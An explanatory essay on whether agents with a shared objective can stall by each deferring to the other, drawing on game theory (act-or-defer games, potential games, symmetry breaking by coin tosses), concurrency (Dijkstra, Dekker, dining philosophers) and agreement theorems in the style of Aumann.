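# Can agents with shared objectives get stuck in circular mutual deference?

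## What mutual deference is and what the question assumes

Mutual deference occurs when two agents each leave the same decision to the other. An agent is anything that can choose between actions, such as a person, a committee or a computer program. If the two have opposed interests, mutual deference is easy to explain, since each may hope that the other will take on the burden of acting. The harder case is that of common-payoff agents, which receive the same utility (a score for how good an outcome is) from every outcome. These agents want exactly the same thing, so it is odd to think that they could fail to make a decision.

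Suppose Alice and Bob run a small charity with money for one well. The well can go at a north site or a south site, and the driller needs an answer by a fixed hour. Alice and Bob care only about how many people end up with clean water, and they count those people in the same way. Each can either name a site or send the driller a note that leaves the choice to the other. If only one of them names a site, the driller drills there. If both leave the choice to the other, there is no well, which both consider worse than a well at either site. If both name a site, the outcome depends on the driller's rule for clashes. Different rules create different incentives, so it is best to leave the rule open for now.

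Deference can also be circular in a larger group. For example, Alice leaves the choice to Bob, Bob leaves it to Carol, and Carol leaves it to Alice. Mutual deference is the two-agent case of this circular delegation.

### Handing over a belief and handing over a decision

Ordinary English uses "defer" for both deference of belief and delegation, which causes some confusion. In deference of belief, Bob adopts Alice's opinion, so if she thinks it 80% likely that the north site has water, he comes to think so too. In delegation, which is the kind involved in mutual deference, Bob lets Alice choose the site, whatever she thinks.

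Philosophers have one principle for deferring opinions and another for deferring decisions. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, discuss a rule called Reflection, which requires you to adopt an expert's probabilities on the supposition that the expert holds them. In symbols, π(·|P = ρ) = ρ, where π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's (whatever they are) and ρ for one particular set that the expert might hold. Under their preferred rule, Value, you defer to an expert when you would rather make any decision with the expert's opinions than with your own. Their slogan is "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", but the two rules are equivalent when you defer to the expert on every question and the expert has no doubt about being the expert, and they differ otherwise.

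The essay *Local Trust*, which builds on that paper, gives an example of a weather forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Your own figure is 40%. If you heard her say 75%, you would move only to 70%, because you think she is a little overconfident at that level. Now suppose someone is going to offer you a bet on rain, and you must settle in advance which of you will decide whether to take it, without hearing her forecast first. Whatever the stakes turn out to be, you expect to do at least as well by letting her choose. So you would delegate the decision to her even though you would not adopt her probability. Someone can also adopt another person's probability without delegating, as when Bob asks Alice for her estimate, adopts it, and rings the driller himself.

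By these definitions, two agents can defer to each other's beliefs and still reach a decision. Suppose Alice puts the chance of water in the north at 80% and Bob puts it at 40%, and each adopts the other's figure at the same moment. They have swapped opinions, but either of them can still name a site. The well goes undug only when each leaves the choice of site to the other.

Value also assumes that somebody decides. It compares a decision made with your opinions to one made with the expert's, and leaves out the possibility that the expert hands the power of attorney straight back to you.

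### Deadlock, livelock and "After you"

When no decision comes, the agents are stalled. Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of stall, deadlock and livelock. Oracle's tutorials for the programming language Java describe deadlock as two or more threads (strands of a program that run side by side) blocking forever, each waiting for the other. Alice and Bob are in deadlock if each has sent the note and is waiting by the phone. In livelock, Oracle says, the threads are "too busy responding to each other to resume work".

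The standard example of livelock is two people meeting in a narrow corridor, called Alice and Bob on the course page *Liveliness and Performance*. Alice steps to her left to let Bob pass. At the same moment, Bob steps to his right to let her pass, which is the same side because they are face to face. Both notice and step back across, again at the same moment. If they keep switching sides at the same time, they never get past each other, even though both keep moving.

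Livelock can also occur in the well example. Alice writes "north" and Bob writes "south". Each sees the other's note, assumes the other had a good reason, and changes to match, so their answers are now swapped. They can repeat this until the driller leaves. An observer would see no activity in a deadlock but could mistake livelock for diligent work. Both are failures of liveness, which the course page sums up as "Something useful eventually happens within an activity". For a procedure meant to settle a question, liveness means that it eventually produces a decision.

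Computer scientists met this problem early. Dijkstra (1965), in *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, considered several computers that must each occasionally run a "critical section", a part of the program that only one computer may run at a time. Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, gives the example of two processes that must not use the same printer at the same time. Dijkstra's computers can communicate only by reading and writing to shared memory. He asked for a solution that treats all the computers alike, with no fixed priority, and assumes nothing about their speeds. A computer that stops well outside its critical section must not hold up the rest. If several computers are about to enter their critical sections, no combination of finite speeds may let the decision about which goes first continue "until eternity". He said this last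 requirement rules out any solution in which "After you"-"After you" blocking is possible, however improbable.

His monograph *Cooperating sequential processes* shows how easily such blocking arises by going through attempts that fail. In one attempt, each of two processes raises a flag when it is about to enter, then waits while the other's flag is up. This rule is safe because the two can never enter together. But if both raise their flags before either checks, both wait forever, which is deadlock. The next attempt tries to fix this by having a process that finds the other's flag up lower its own and start again. Neither process has to block now, but if their speeds happen to match, each checks only when the other's flag is up, and both lower their flags and retry forever, which is livelock.

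Dijkstra admitted that people live quite happily with the second arrangement. When a telephone call drops, both people redial, find the line engaged, and try again a little later. After a few attempts one gets through, because they don't wait for exactly the same time. He would not rely on this for machines, since "our parties might very well be identical!" Likewise, the more alike Alice and Bob are in their habits and reasoning, the less they can count on a chance difference between them.

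The first correct solution for two processes came from the mathematician Th. J. Dekker. He kept the flags and added a shared variable, "turn", which holds the number of one of the two processes. It matters only when both flags are up. The process whose number it holds then keeps its flag raised, while the other lowers its flag and waits. On leaving the critical section, a process sets "turn" to the other's number. The two programs are mirror images, and "turn" could start with either number, so neither process is permanently favoured. At any moment, though, "turn" holds the number of just one of them, and both can read it. Lamport describes a simpler algorithm that also avoids the blocking, but only by always giving priority to the lower-numbered process, a fixed priority that Dijkstra had ruled out.

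Lamport finds it remarkable that the "After you" requirement must hold in every possible execution, so a method that nearly always works does not satisfy it. This is a stricter standard than most people would apply to a charity, and the question of whether agents can stall is worth separating from how often they will.

Dijkstra's result shows that processes can follow a procedure that never stalls when they run programs written for them and share memory that both can read reliably. The precedent is limited because Alice and Bob choose their own moves and may have nothing like "turn" to consult. The practical problem also persisted after 1965. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, studied warehouse robots that block one another's way and found that learned strategies did better than fixed rules in crowded layouts, while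 the rules remained competitive where the robots had room to manoeuvre.

### What each knows about the other

So far we have assumed that Alice and Bob both know a decision is due. Now suppose the deadline falls either today or tomorrow. The driller has told Alice which, and has left a notice in Bob's mailbox, but Alice can't tell whether Bob has opened it. There are four possible states of the world, and for each one the table lists the other states that Alice and Bob can't rule out.

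| True state | Alice cannot rule out | Bob cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Today, opened | Today, unopened | Nothing else |
| Today, unopened | Today, opened | Tomorrow, unopened |
| Tomorrow, opened | Tomorrow, unopened | Nothing else |
| Tomorrow, unopened | Tomorrow, opened | Today, unopened |

Economists call such a division an information partition. It sorts the states into cells, and an agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives this example in abstract form and uses the cells to define knowledge. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell that contains the true state. Formally, Kᵢ(A) = {ω : Πᵢ(ω) ⊆ A}, where ω is a state, Πᵢ(ω) is agent i's cell around it, and A is the set of states in which the fact holds.

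Suppose the deadline is today and Bob has opened the notice. Alice knows the deadline is today because that is true in both states in her cell. Bob knows it too, because his cell contains only the true state. The deadline is therefore mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it. But Alice does not know that Bob knows, because her cell includes the state in which the notice is unopened. If she leaves the choice to him, then for all she knows, he thinks he may have until tomorrow.

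Common knowledge requires not only that everyone knows the fact, but also that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, count these steps as degrees of mutual knowledge, with common knowledge as the limit. The deadline reaches only the first degree. Liang checks for common knowledge without going through every degree by imagining an ant that starts at the true state and can move any number of times to another state in the same cell, using either Alice's cells or Bob's. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state the ant can reach. From "today, opened" the ant can cross Alice's cell to "today, unopened", and from there it can cross Bob's cell to "tomorrow, unopened", where the fact is false.

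If the driller had announced the date with both of them in the room and in plain view of each other, the date would have become common knowledge at once.

A partition records what agents can tell apart, but it contains no probabilities. Most of the theory adds them by assuming a common prior, a single probability distribution that all the agents start from before they receive private information. Any difference between their opinions then comes from a difference in what they have seen. If each of the four states has a prior probability of 1/4, Alice puts the chance that Bob has opened the notice at 1/2 once she learns that the deadline is today. If Bob hasn't opened it, he puts the chance that the deadline is today at 1/2. Common knowledge and a common prior are also the main premises of the agreement theorems, which limit how far rational agents can openly disagree. These theorems therefore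 bear on whether two agents could each go on thinking that the other is the better person to decide.

### What a shared objective settles

Agents with a shared objective have no conflict over outcomes, so neither Alice nor Bob can gain by holding out or by misleading the other into a worse choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves "conflict" for agents whose objectives differ, and uses "miscoordination" for agents that share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The paper predicts that such failures will become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though it says they may be a risk in the near term. This prediction is not a finding, and the corridor gives some reason for caution, since Alice and Bob got stuck there by responding to each other.

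Agents who want the same outcome can still differ in what they know, what they believe about each other, and when they act. If Alice has read the survey of the north site and Bob the survey of the south site, they may favour different sites. They may also be wrong about each other. Alice might think Bob is the better judge when he is not, or that he is about to ring the driller when he isn't. They could even be unsure of the shared objective. As Liang notes, games of complete information assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than the payoffs being the same. Bob also faces a different problem if he sees Alice's note before writing his own than if they both write at once.

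The shared objective also does not determine who should choose. A well in the north serves the same people whether Alice chose the site and Bob deferred to her, or Bob chose it and Alice deferred to him, so both agents value the two outcomes equally.

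## Whether a shared objective gives someone a reason to act

Alice and Bob don't mind which of them chooses the site, but they both mind if nobody does. Whether this gets one of them to act depends partly on what the driller does if they both name a site. Suppose he charges a fee for sorting it out, and the fee comes out of the money for the well.

### The act-or-defer game

A well without a clash scores 1, and no well scores 0. A well after a clash scores 1 − c, where c is the penalty for the clash, a number between 0 and 1. In the extreme case of c = 1, a well after a clash is no better than no well. Alice and Bob choose without seeing each other's choice, and both receive the score in the table.

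| | Bob acts | Bob defers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice acts | 1 − c | 1 |
| Alice defers | 1 | 0 |

If Alice expects Bob to defer, she gets 0 by deferring and 1 by acting, so she should act. The same goes for Bob. Both deferring is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no agent could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If Alice expects Bob to act, she should defer, because a second name would lower the score by c. So there are two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice, one where Alice acts and Bob defers, and one where Bob acts and Alice defers. The score is 1 in either case.

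Usually Alice won't be sure what Bob will do. If she thinks he will act with probability q, then acting is worth 1 − cq and deferring is worth q, so she should act whenever q is below 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 1/2 when a clash ruins everything, and higher when it doesn't. At c = 0.1 it is about 0.91, so Alice should name a site unless she is at least 91% sure that Bob will. They can both defer deliberately only if each is at least that confident, wrongly, that the other will act. So in this game, rational agents who want the same outcome will both defer only if they have badly mistaken expectations about each other, or if they choose at random and are unlucky.

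### Revising in turn and revising at once

Now suppose they can see each other's current choice and revise their own until the deadline. If they take turns, the revising soon stops. Economists explain this with the idea of a potential game, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out in 1996. In such a game there is a single function Φ, defined on the outcomes, that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its move alone, the change in its payoff equals the change in Φ:

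uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵢ is its old move, a′ᵢ is its new move, and a₋ᵢ is everyone else's moves. Every common-payoff game is a potential game, because the shared payoff can serve as Φ. Each time one agent changes its move to improve its payoff, the shared payoff rises, so the agents never return to an earlier outcome. If there are finitely many outcomes, the improvements must end at one where no agent can improve the payoff alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. In the act-or-defer game, one revision is enough. If both agents are deferring, the first to revise its move should act, and the other then has no reason to change.

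This argument fails if they revise at the same moment. If both start by deferring, each one's best reply is to act, so both act. They clash, so each one's best reply is now to defer, and both defer again. With c = 0.5, the shared score alternates between 0 and 0.5 until the deadline. As in the corridor, either person's revision would have helped if the other had not changed too.

Slightly irregular timing can end the circular deference. Suppose that at each step Alice and Bob each revise independently with probability 1/2. Exactly one of them then moves in half of the steps, and after that neither wants to move again.

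### A job that needs both of them

The incentives change if the driller wants two signatures. Suppose the score is 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. If Bob isn't going to sign, Alice's signature achieves nothing, and the same holds for Bob, so it is an equilibrium for each to leave signing to the other. The equilibrium is weak because signing can't hurt, and any chance that Bob will sign gives Alice a reason to sign too. But if a lone signature forfeits a deposit, whoever signs alone makes both of them worse off, and neither can end the stall without the other.

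Improvements made by one agent at a time must still end, but here they end immediately, in a bad outcome, because neither agent can improve it alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, repeat an old observation from the economics of teams that the best outcome of a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. So Alice and Bob would have no reason to leave the best outcome, but they may also stay in worse ones. A shared objective makes a stall unstable only when one agent can improve the outcome by ending the stall alone.

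### Identical agents

In the act-or-defer game, the agents get the best score, 1, only if one acts and the other defers. Alice and Bob can't do this if they are copies of the same deterministic program (one that involves no chance) and receive the same inputs, because they will make the same move. They score 1 − c if the program acts and 0 if it defers.

Letting the copies talk doesn't help by itself. The lecture chapter *Leader election* gives a short proof for networks in which exactly one process has to declare itself the leader. Two copies that start in the same state send each other the same message, so both move to the same next state, and this repeats in every later round. If one declares itself leader, the other does so at the same time.

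Dana Angluin published the classic result of this kind in 1980, for processors connected in a ring. Itai and Rodeh report in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* that she showed no single program, run on every processor, can pick a unique leader in finite time on a ring of arbitrary size. Her argument uses a ring of four in which opposite processors are always in the same state. If one marks itself as the leader, so does the one opposite, so the program either produces two leaders or runs forever. Giving the processors the size of the ring does not always help.

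These proofs establish only that identical processors can stay in step. If one runs slightly faster than the other, that could be enough to separate them, but Dijkstra refused to rely on that sort of luck.

Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved a similar result about shared resources using Dijkstra's puzzle of the dining philosophers, who sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. Lehmann and Rabin showed that no solution can be deterministic, symmetric, free of deadlock and "truly distributed", meaning that there is no central memory or process that everyone can reach. Their proof uses a scheduler that repeatedly goes round the table, letting each philosopher take one small step in turn. If the philosophers all start a round in the same state,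 they all end it in the same state, so none of them ever gets ahead of the others.

Dekker's algorithm is deterministic and never stalls, but it doesn't contradict this, because its two processes are numbered and its shared variable "turn" starts out holding one of those numbers. Lehmann and Rabin rule out such a starting value by requiring every shared variable to start with the same value, because different starting values would be an easy way to give the philosophers different instructions. Copies therefore need to toss coins or have something that tells them apart, such as a name or a role.

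### Tossing a coin

Suppose Alice and Bob each act with the same probability p, independently of each other. Their expected score is

V(p) = 2p(1 − p) + (1 − c)p² = 2p − (1 + c)p²

where 2p(1 − p) is the chance that exactly one acts and p² is the chance of a clash. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/(1 + c), and the expected score at that point is also 1/(1 + c).

| Cost of a clash, c | Best p | Expected score | Score if both always act | Chance that both defer |
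|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 25% |

When a clash does little harm, the agents have little reason to flip a coin, and both might as well act. When a clash is as bad as no decision, half of all attempts fail, a quarter because both agents act and a quarter because neither does.

The failures matter much less if Alice and Bob can try again. With c = 1 and fresh tosses in every round, the chance that they have still not succeeded after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a thousand after ten rounds. They need two rounds on average.

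That assumes they can undo a clash. Suppose instead that the first clash is final, so they get another round only if both deferred. Working backwards from the last round, the best shared rule is for each agent to act with probability 1/(k + c) when k rounds remain, which gives an expected score of k/(k + c). With ten rounds and c = 1, they score about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.999 if clashes can be undone. Each agent acts in the first round with a probability of only 1/11. Both nearly always defer in the early rounds, yet the chance that neither ever acts is (1/11)², or less than 1%. So frequent mutual deference can be the best that two identical agents can do, rather than a sign that something has gone wrong, when they have many rounds left and can't undo a clash.

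Larger groups can use the same method. If exactly one of n agents must act, any other result is worthless, and each agent acts independently with probability p, the chance of success is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest at p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The maximum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.387 for ten, and it tends to 1/e, or about 0.368, as the group grows. With ten agents, there is a 35% chance that nobody acts and a 26% chance that more than one does.

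Itai and Rodeh use this step to build a method for choosing a leader. In each round, each of the a processors still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. The processors count the candidates by passing a message around the ring for each one. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, the same a processors try again. Itai and Rodeh show that the average number of rounds approaches 2.44 as the ring grows, compared with about 2.72 if all the processors on the ring started afresh each round. The processors must know the size of the ring, and each needs an independent source of random numbers. Two copies using the same random seed would draw the same numbers and keep making the same choices.

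Coin tosses also help the dining philosophers avoid deadlock. In Lehmann and Rabin's method, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose left or right, waits for the chopstick on that side and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, she takes it and eats. If not, she puts the first one down and tosses again. Deadlock has probability zero, even if an adversary who has seen every past toss decides who moves next. One philosopher can still go hungry forever while others eat, but common-payoff agents need only the weaker guarantee that somebody acts.

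Lynch, Saias and Segala later proved a bound on the wait, which is cited in *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a tool that checks probabilistic systems. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one unit of time to take a step, then whenever someone is hungry, some philosopher starts eating within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. But Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms fail when philosophers can share chopsticks in arbitrary patterns, and proposed a method based on random priorities instead.

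Coin tossing cannot guarantee a result by a fixed time. The chapter *Leader election* points out that if it could, a programmer could write down one set of tosses in advance and get a deterministic method, which the earlier proof rules out. Random retry therefore fails Dijkstra's "After you" requirement, though for a charity with time for ten attempts, a failure rate of one in a thousand is probably fine.

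### Whether one agent can improve on the coin

If Alice and Bob each decide at random whether to act, and Bob acts with probability 1/(1 + c), Alice's expected score is 1/(1 + c) whatever she does. Making up her mind therefore helps only if Bob responds.

Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in any common-payoff game in which interchangeable agents use the same strategy. If no small change to that shared strategy would raise the payoff, then no single agent can raise it by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change. Their example has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The taxis score 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. Subtracting 1 from each score gives the act-or-defer game with c = 1. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each choose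 a group by tossing a fair coin.

The proof starts from the assumption that one agent could gain by switching to some action. If all the interchangeable agents shift a small enough amount of probability towards that action, the shift will almost never change what more than one of them does, and a change by one agent is an improvement on average. The shift therefore improves the shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that no small change could.

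Alice and Bob can raise their expected score by changing their strategies together. If Alice becomes slightly more likely to act and Bob slightly less likely, both by an amount ε, their expected score rises by (1 + c)ε². If both become more likely to act by ε, it falls by (1 + c)ε². Emmons and colleagues show that, except in some degenerate games, small joint changes can improve on any locally best shared strategy that involves randomness. They also searched for the best shared strategies in computer-generated games with two to five players. Among games with randomly drawn payoffs, between 36% and 60% had a best shared strategy that involved randomness and was therefore unstable.

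They regard this instability as potentially bad news because it could cause coordination failures. For Alice and Bob it is partly good news, because a small accidental difference can grow into a division of roles. Once Bob notices that Alice acts a little more often than he does, he has a reason to defer, which gives her a reason to act even more often. But Bob has to notice the difference, and if both start acting more often, or both less often, they do worse.

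### Conventions about who moves

Agents can decide who chooses more quickly by comparing names than by tossing coins. In the simplest method for choosing a leader from a ring of processors with distinct numbers, each processor sends its number to the next and passes on only numbers larger than its own. The processor that gets its own number back is the leader. Alice and Bob could likewise agree that whoever's name comes first in the alphabet chooses. They have to agree on the rule because the names don't determine whether the first or the last should choose. If Alice assumes the last chooses and Bob assumes the first does, both will defer.

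Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied what agents should do if they have had no chance to agree beforehand. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 if they choose the same one. With nothing to distinguish the levers, they can only choose at random, and they match a tenth of the time. If matching on one of the levers scores 0.9 instead of 1, both should choose that lever, because it is the only one they can both single out. Choosing at random among the other nine gives an expected score of only 0.11.

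Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a partner that follows the same strategy but with interchangeable features of the game randomly relabelled, so the agent can't come to depend on an arbitrary convention. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Agents trained in the usual way scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. In one mismatched pair, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second". With other-play, the average score between separately trained agents rose to 15.3. Adding a training task designed for Hanabi raised it to 22.1, compared with 17.7 for that task without other-play.

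Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with one trained in the usual way. The sample is small and the researchers call the results preliminary, but the gap is large.

Other-play does not remove every tie. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a counterexample with two levers and two rounds. Matching scores 1 and failing to match scores −1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. If they match by luck in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Other-play rates these two plans equally. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will fail to match in the second round whenever they matched in the first.

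Treutlein and colleagues fix this by giving all the players the same rule for ranking tied plans, and they prove that the result is optimal for the problem as formally defined. They then argue that the definition must be wrong, because a shared but arbitrary ranking is the kind of prior agreement the players were supposed to do without. They suggest letting designers share general ideas but not code or random seeds, and admit that the line between the two is vague.

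Another of their games is closer to Alice and Bob's problem. Two agents try to match levers over two rounds, and one of them also has an unrelated job in a third. If they fail to match in the first round, one should switch levers and the other should stay. The extra job distinguishes the agents, and the strategies that score highest under other-play use this difference to decide which one switches. But the job doesn't determine whether the agent that has it should switch or stay. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer each agent to toss a coin, even though this scores lower on the formal measure.

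## Whether agents can agree that the other should decide

In the act-or-defer game, Alice and Bob don't mind which of them names the site. Suppose instead that one of them would choose a better site, but they aren't sure who. If Alice thinks Bob would choose better and Bob thinks Alice would, each has a good reason to defer, and these beliefs make them stall. Talking ought to help, since each would learn that the other disagrees about who is the better judge, and at least one of them should wonder why. The agreement theorems make this idea precise, and they rule out some kinds of mutual deference but not others.

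### Aumann's theorem

The original theorem is about probabilities. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability someone assigns to an event after taking private information into account. Alice and Bob may have read different surveys, but if it is common knowledge that she puts the chance of water in the north at *a* and he puts it at *b*, then *a* = *b*.

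The proof uses the ant that moves between states in the same cell. Let M be the set of states the ant can reach from the true state, and let H be the event that the north has water.

1. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds everywhere in M, so Alice's posterior is a in every state in M.
2. The ant can move anywhere within a cell, so M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Call them C₁, …, Cₖ. In each one P(H | Cⱼ) = a, which means that P(H ∩ Cⱼ) = a·P(Cⱼ).
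3. Adding these up over all the cells gives P(H ∩ M) = a·P(M), so P(H | M) = a.
4. M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, and the same sum for him gives P(H | M) = b. Therefore a = b.

Step 3 is the main step of the argument. If Alice's probability is the same in every cell, the average over the cells is also that probability, however her information divides M. Leifer and Duarte's version of the theorem explicitly identifies the shared probability as the probability of H given only what is common knowledge.

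### From probabilities to actions

Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended the theorem from probabilities to actions. Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann attributed to Bacharach in their 1997 survey, *Agreeing to Disagree*. A chief of police puts two detectives on a murder case and forbids them to exchange information. They went to the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusion from the same clues. The night before each must decide whom to arrest, they meet in the locker room and tell each other their plans, but nothing about their evidence. Once their plans are common knowledge, the detectives must be planning to arrest the same person.

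They learned a decision procedure at police school. It is a function D that assigns an action to each body of information, which is the set of states that an agent can't rule out. Agents are like-minded if they would take the same action given the same information, which here means that they use the same D.

The theorem also requires D to satisfy the sure-thing principle. If D gives the same action for each of several non-overlapping sets of states, it must give that action for their union. For example, a detective who would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain is type A, B, AB or O should arrest him without having the stain tested.

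The proof is the same as the earlier one, with D in place of the probability. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice will take action x and Bob will take action y. Alice takes x in each of her cells inside M, so by the sure-thing principle D(M) = x. Bob takes y in each of his, so D(M) = y. D assigns only one action to M, so x = y.

As step 3 showed, posterior probabilities satisfy the sure-thing principle, so Aumann's theorem is a special case. Tarbush (2016), in *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results*, credits Cave with observing that expected values also satisfy it, as do actions chosen to maximise an expected value.

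### Naming the person who should decide

Applying this theorem to delegation requires a short inference. Let the two actions be naming Alice and naming Bob as the person who should choose the site. Let G be the number of people who get clean water if Bob decides minus the number if Alice decides. G can vary from state to state, but it is the same function for both agents because their shared objective means they count the same people. Each agent works out the expected value of G from their own information, then names Bob if it is positive and Alice if it is negative. Because they use the same procedure, they are like-minded. It therefore cannot be common knowledge that Alice names Bob while Bob names Alice.

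Bonanno and Nehring report a result that leads to the same conclusion. It cannot be common knowledge that one agent expects a quantity to be at least some number while the other expects it to be less than that number. Delegation is the case where the quantity is G and the number is zero.

To cover the remaining case of ties, suppose Alice names Bob whenever her expected gain is zero or more, and Bob names Alice whenever his is zero or less. If both names are common knowledge, the average gain over M must be at least zero and at most zero, so it is zero. This requires the expected gain to be exactly zero in every cell inside M, for both of them. If their estimates came from two different surveys, this would be a remarkable coincidence. But if Alice and Bob are copies of each other, or just equally good judges, the gain is zero in every state, and they face the act-or-defer game again, which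 the theorem does not help them resolve.

The argument also depends on the common prior. If Alice has always thought it 60% likely that Bob is the better judge, and Bob has always thought the same of her, they can tell each other so without either learning anything, because their views come from different priors rather than different evidence. The argument also requires G to stay fixed. If Bob would infer something from Alice's handing him the choice, and pick a different site because of it, then the value of his deciding depends on who gave him the choice and why.

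### Four kinds of rock

Suppose that whoever decides must interpret the samples the driller brings up on the day, and that Alice and Bob are each better at interpreting some kinds of rock. There are four kinds, all equally likely. Alice knows from her survey whether the rock is either kind 1 or 2 or else kind 3 or 4. Bob knows from his only whether it is kind 4. The gain from Bob deciding is measured in hundreds of people.

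| Kind of rock | Gain from Bob deciding | Alice's expected gain | Alice names | Bob's expected gain | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Bob | −1/3 | Alice |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Bob | −1/3 | Alice |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | Alice | −1/3 | Alice |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | Alice | 1 | Bob |

If the rock is kind 1, Alice and Bob each name the other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their choices are not common knowledge. Bob can't rule out kind 3, and Alice would name herself if the rock were kind 3. Alice knows that Bob will name her, because he does so for both of the kinds she thinks possible. She therefore knows that they are about to stall, but Bob doesn't.

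Now they announce their choices at the same time. Alice learns only that the rock isn't kind 4, which she already knew. Bob learns that it is kind 1 or 2, because Alice names him only in those cases. His expected gain rises from −1/3 to 1, and both now name Bob.

In this example, Alice knows more about the rock than Bob does but still wants him to decide, because he would read the samples better. If the choice of site depended only on the two surveys, she could have worked out which site Bob would choose and chosen it herself.

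Alice and Bob can each name the other even when each knows what the other thinks. If the gains for kinds 3 and 4 are changed to −5 and 7, Alice's expected gain is 1 whatever her survey shows, so she always names Bob. Bob's expected gain is −1 unless the rock is kind 4, so he names Alice for the first three kinds. If the rock is kind 1, each names the other and each knows it, but this is not common knowledge because Bob can't rule out kind 3. If the rock were kind 3, Alice couldn't rule out kind 4, and if it were kind 4, Bob would name himself. Liang uses the same cells to make this point about probabilities, in an example where one agent puts an event at 1/2, the other puts it at 1/3, and each knows the other's figure.

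In this version, Alice and Bob need two rounds of announcements to agree, because Alice names Bob in the first round whatever she has seen. After Bob's first announcement, they both know the rock isn't kind 4, and Alice would then name herself if it were kind 3. When she names Bob again, he can rule out kind 3 and agrees that he should decide.

### "Let the other decide"

So far Alice and Bob have each named a person. Suppose instead that both follow the rule "let the other decide", whatever the evidence. Like-minded agents take the same action given the same information. Alice and Bob never do, even though their rules are worded identically, because Alice's rule always leads to Bob deciding and Bob's always leads to Alice deciding. Each rule satisfies the sure-thing principle trivially, because its result is always the same. Alice and Bob can announce their rules to each other repeatedly,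 and neither will learn anything that gives them a reason to change.

Relabelling the actions as "I decide" and "you decide" doesn't fix this. The agents then share a procedure, so the theorem applies and they choose the same action, but that action is "you decide", so each defers to the other. The theorem guarantees that agents agree on a label, which only helps if the label refers to the same outcome for both of them.

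Many ordinary rules for deferring refer to the agent who follows them, such as "defer if you're unsure" or "if it's a tie, let the other person choose". If Alice and Bob both follow the second rule, they could compare expected gains correctly and still stall at a tie, because each would let the other choose. If they are equally good judges, the rule will apply every time. "If it's a tie, Alice chooses" avoids the problem because it means the same thing to both.

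Some deference rules that refer to the agent herself can't lead both agents to defer. Tarbush describes a client who will pay an analyst for advice if and only if she knows that the analyst is better informed than she is. If Alice and Bob each defer only on that condition, they can't both defer, because what someone knows is true and two people can't each be better informed than the other. They could both defer if the rule required only that each think the other is likely to be better informed.

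### Treating each other as experts

There is a parallel result for deference of belief. Let X be Alice's probability that the north has water and Y be Bob's. Before they read their surveys, both figures are uncertain. Suppose Bob treats Alice as an expert in the sense of Reflection, so he would adopt whatever figure he heard from her. His own figure must then be the average of the figures he might hear, which means that E[X | Y] = Y. If Alice treats Bob as an expert in the same way, E[Y | X] = X. Suppose both conditions hold under one common prior. Averaging over everything that might happen,

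E[XY] = E[Y · E[X | Y]] = E[Y²]

E[XY] = E[X · E[Y | X]] = E[X²]

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²] = 0

A square is never negative, so (X − Y)² can average zero only if X = Y with probability 1. The proof works for any two quantities with finite variance, which probabilities always have because they lie between 0 and 1.

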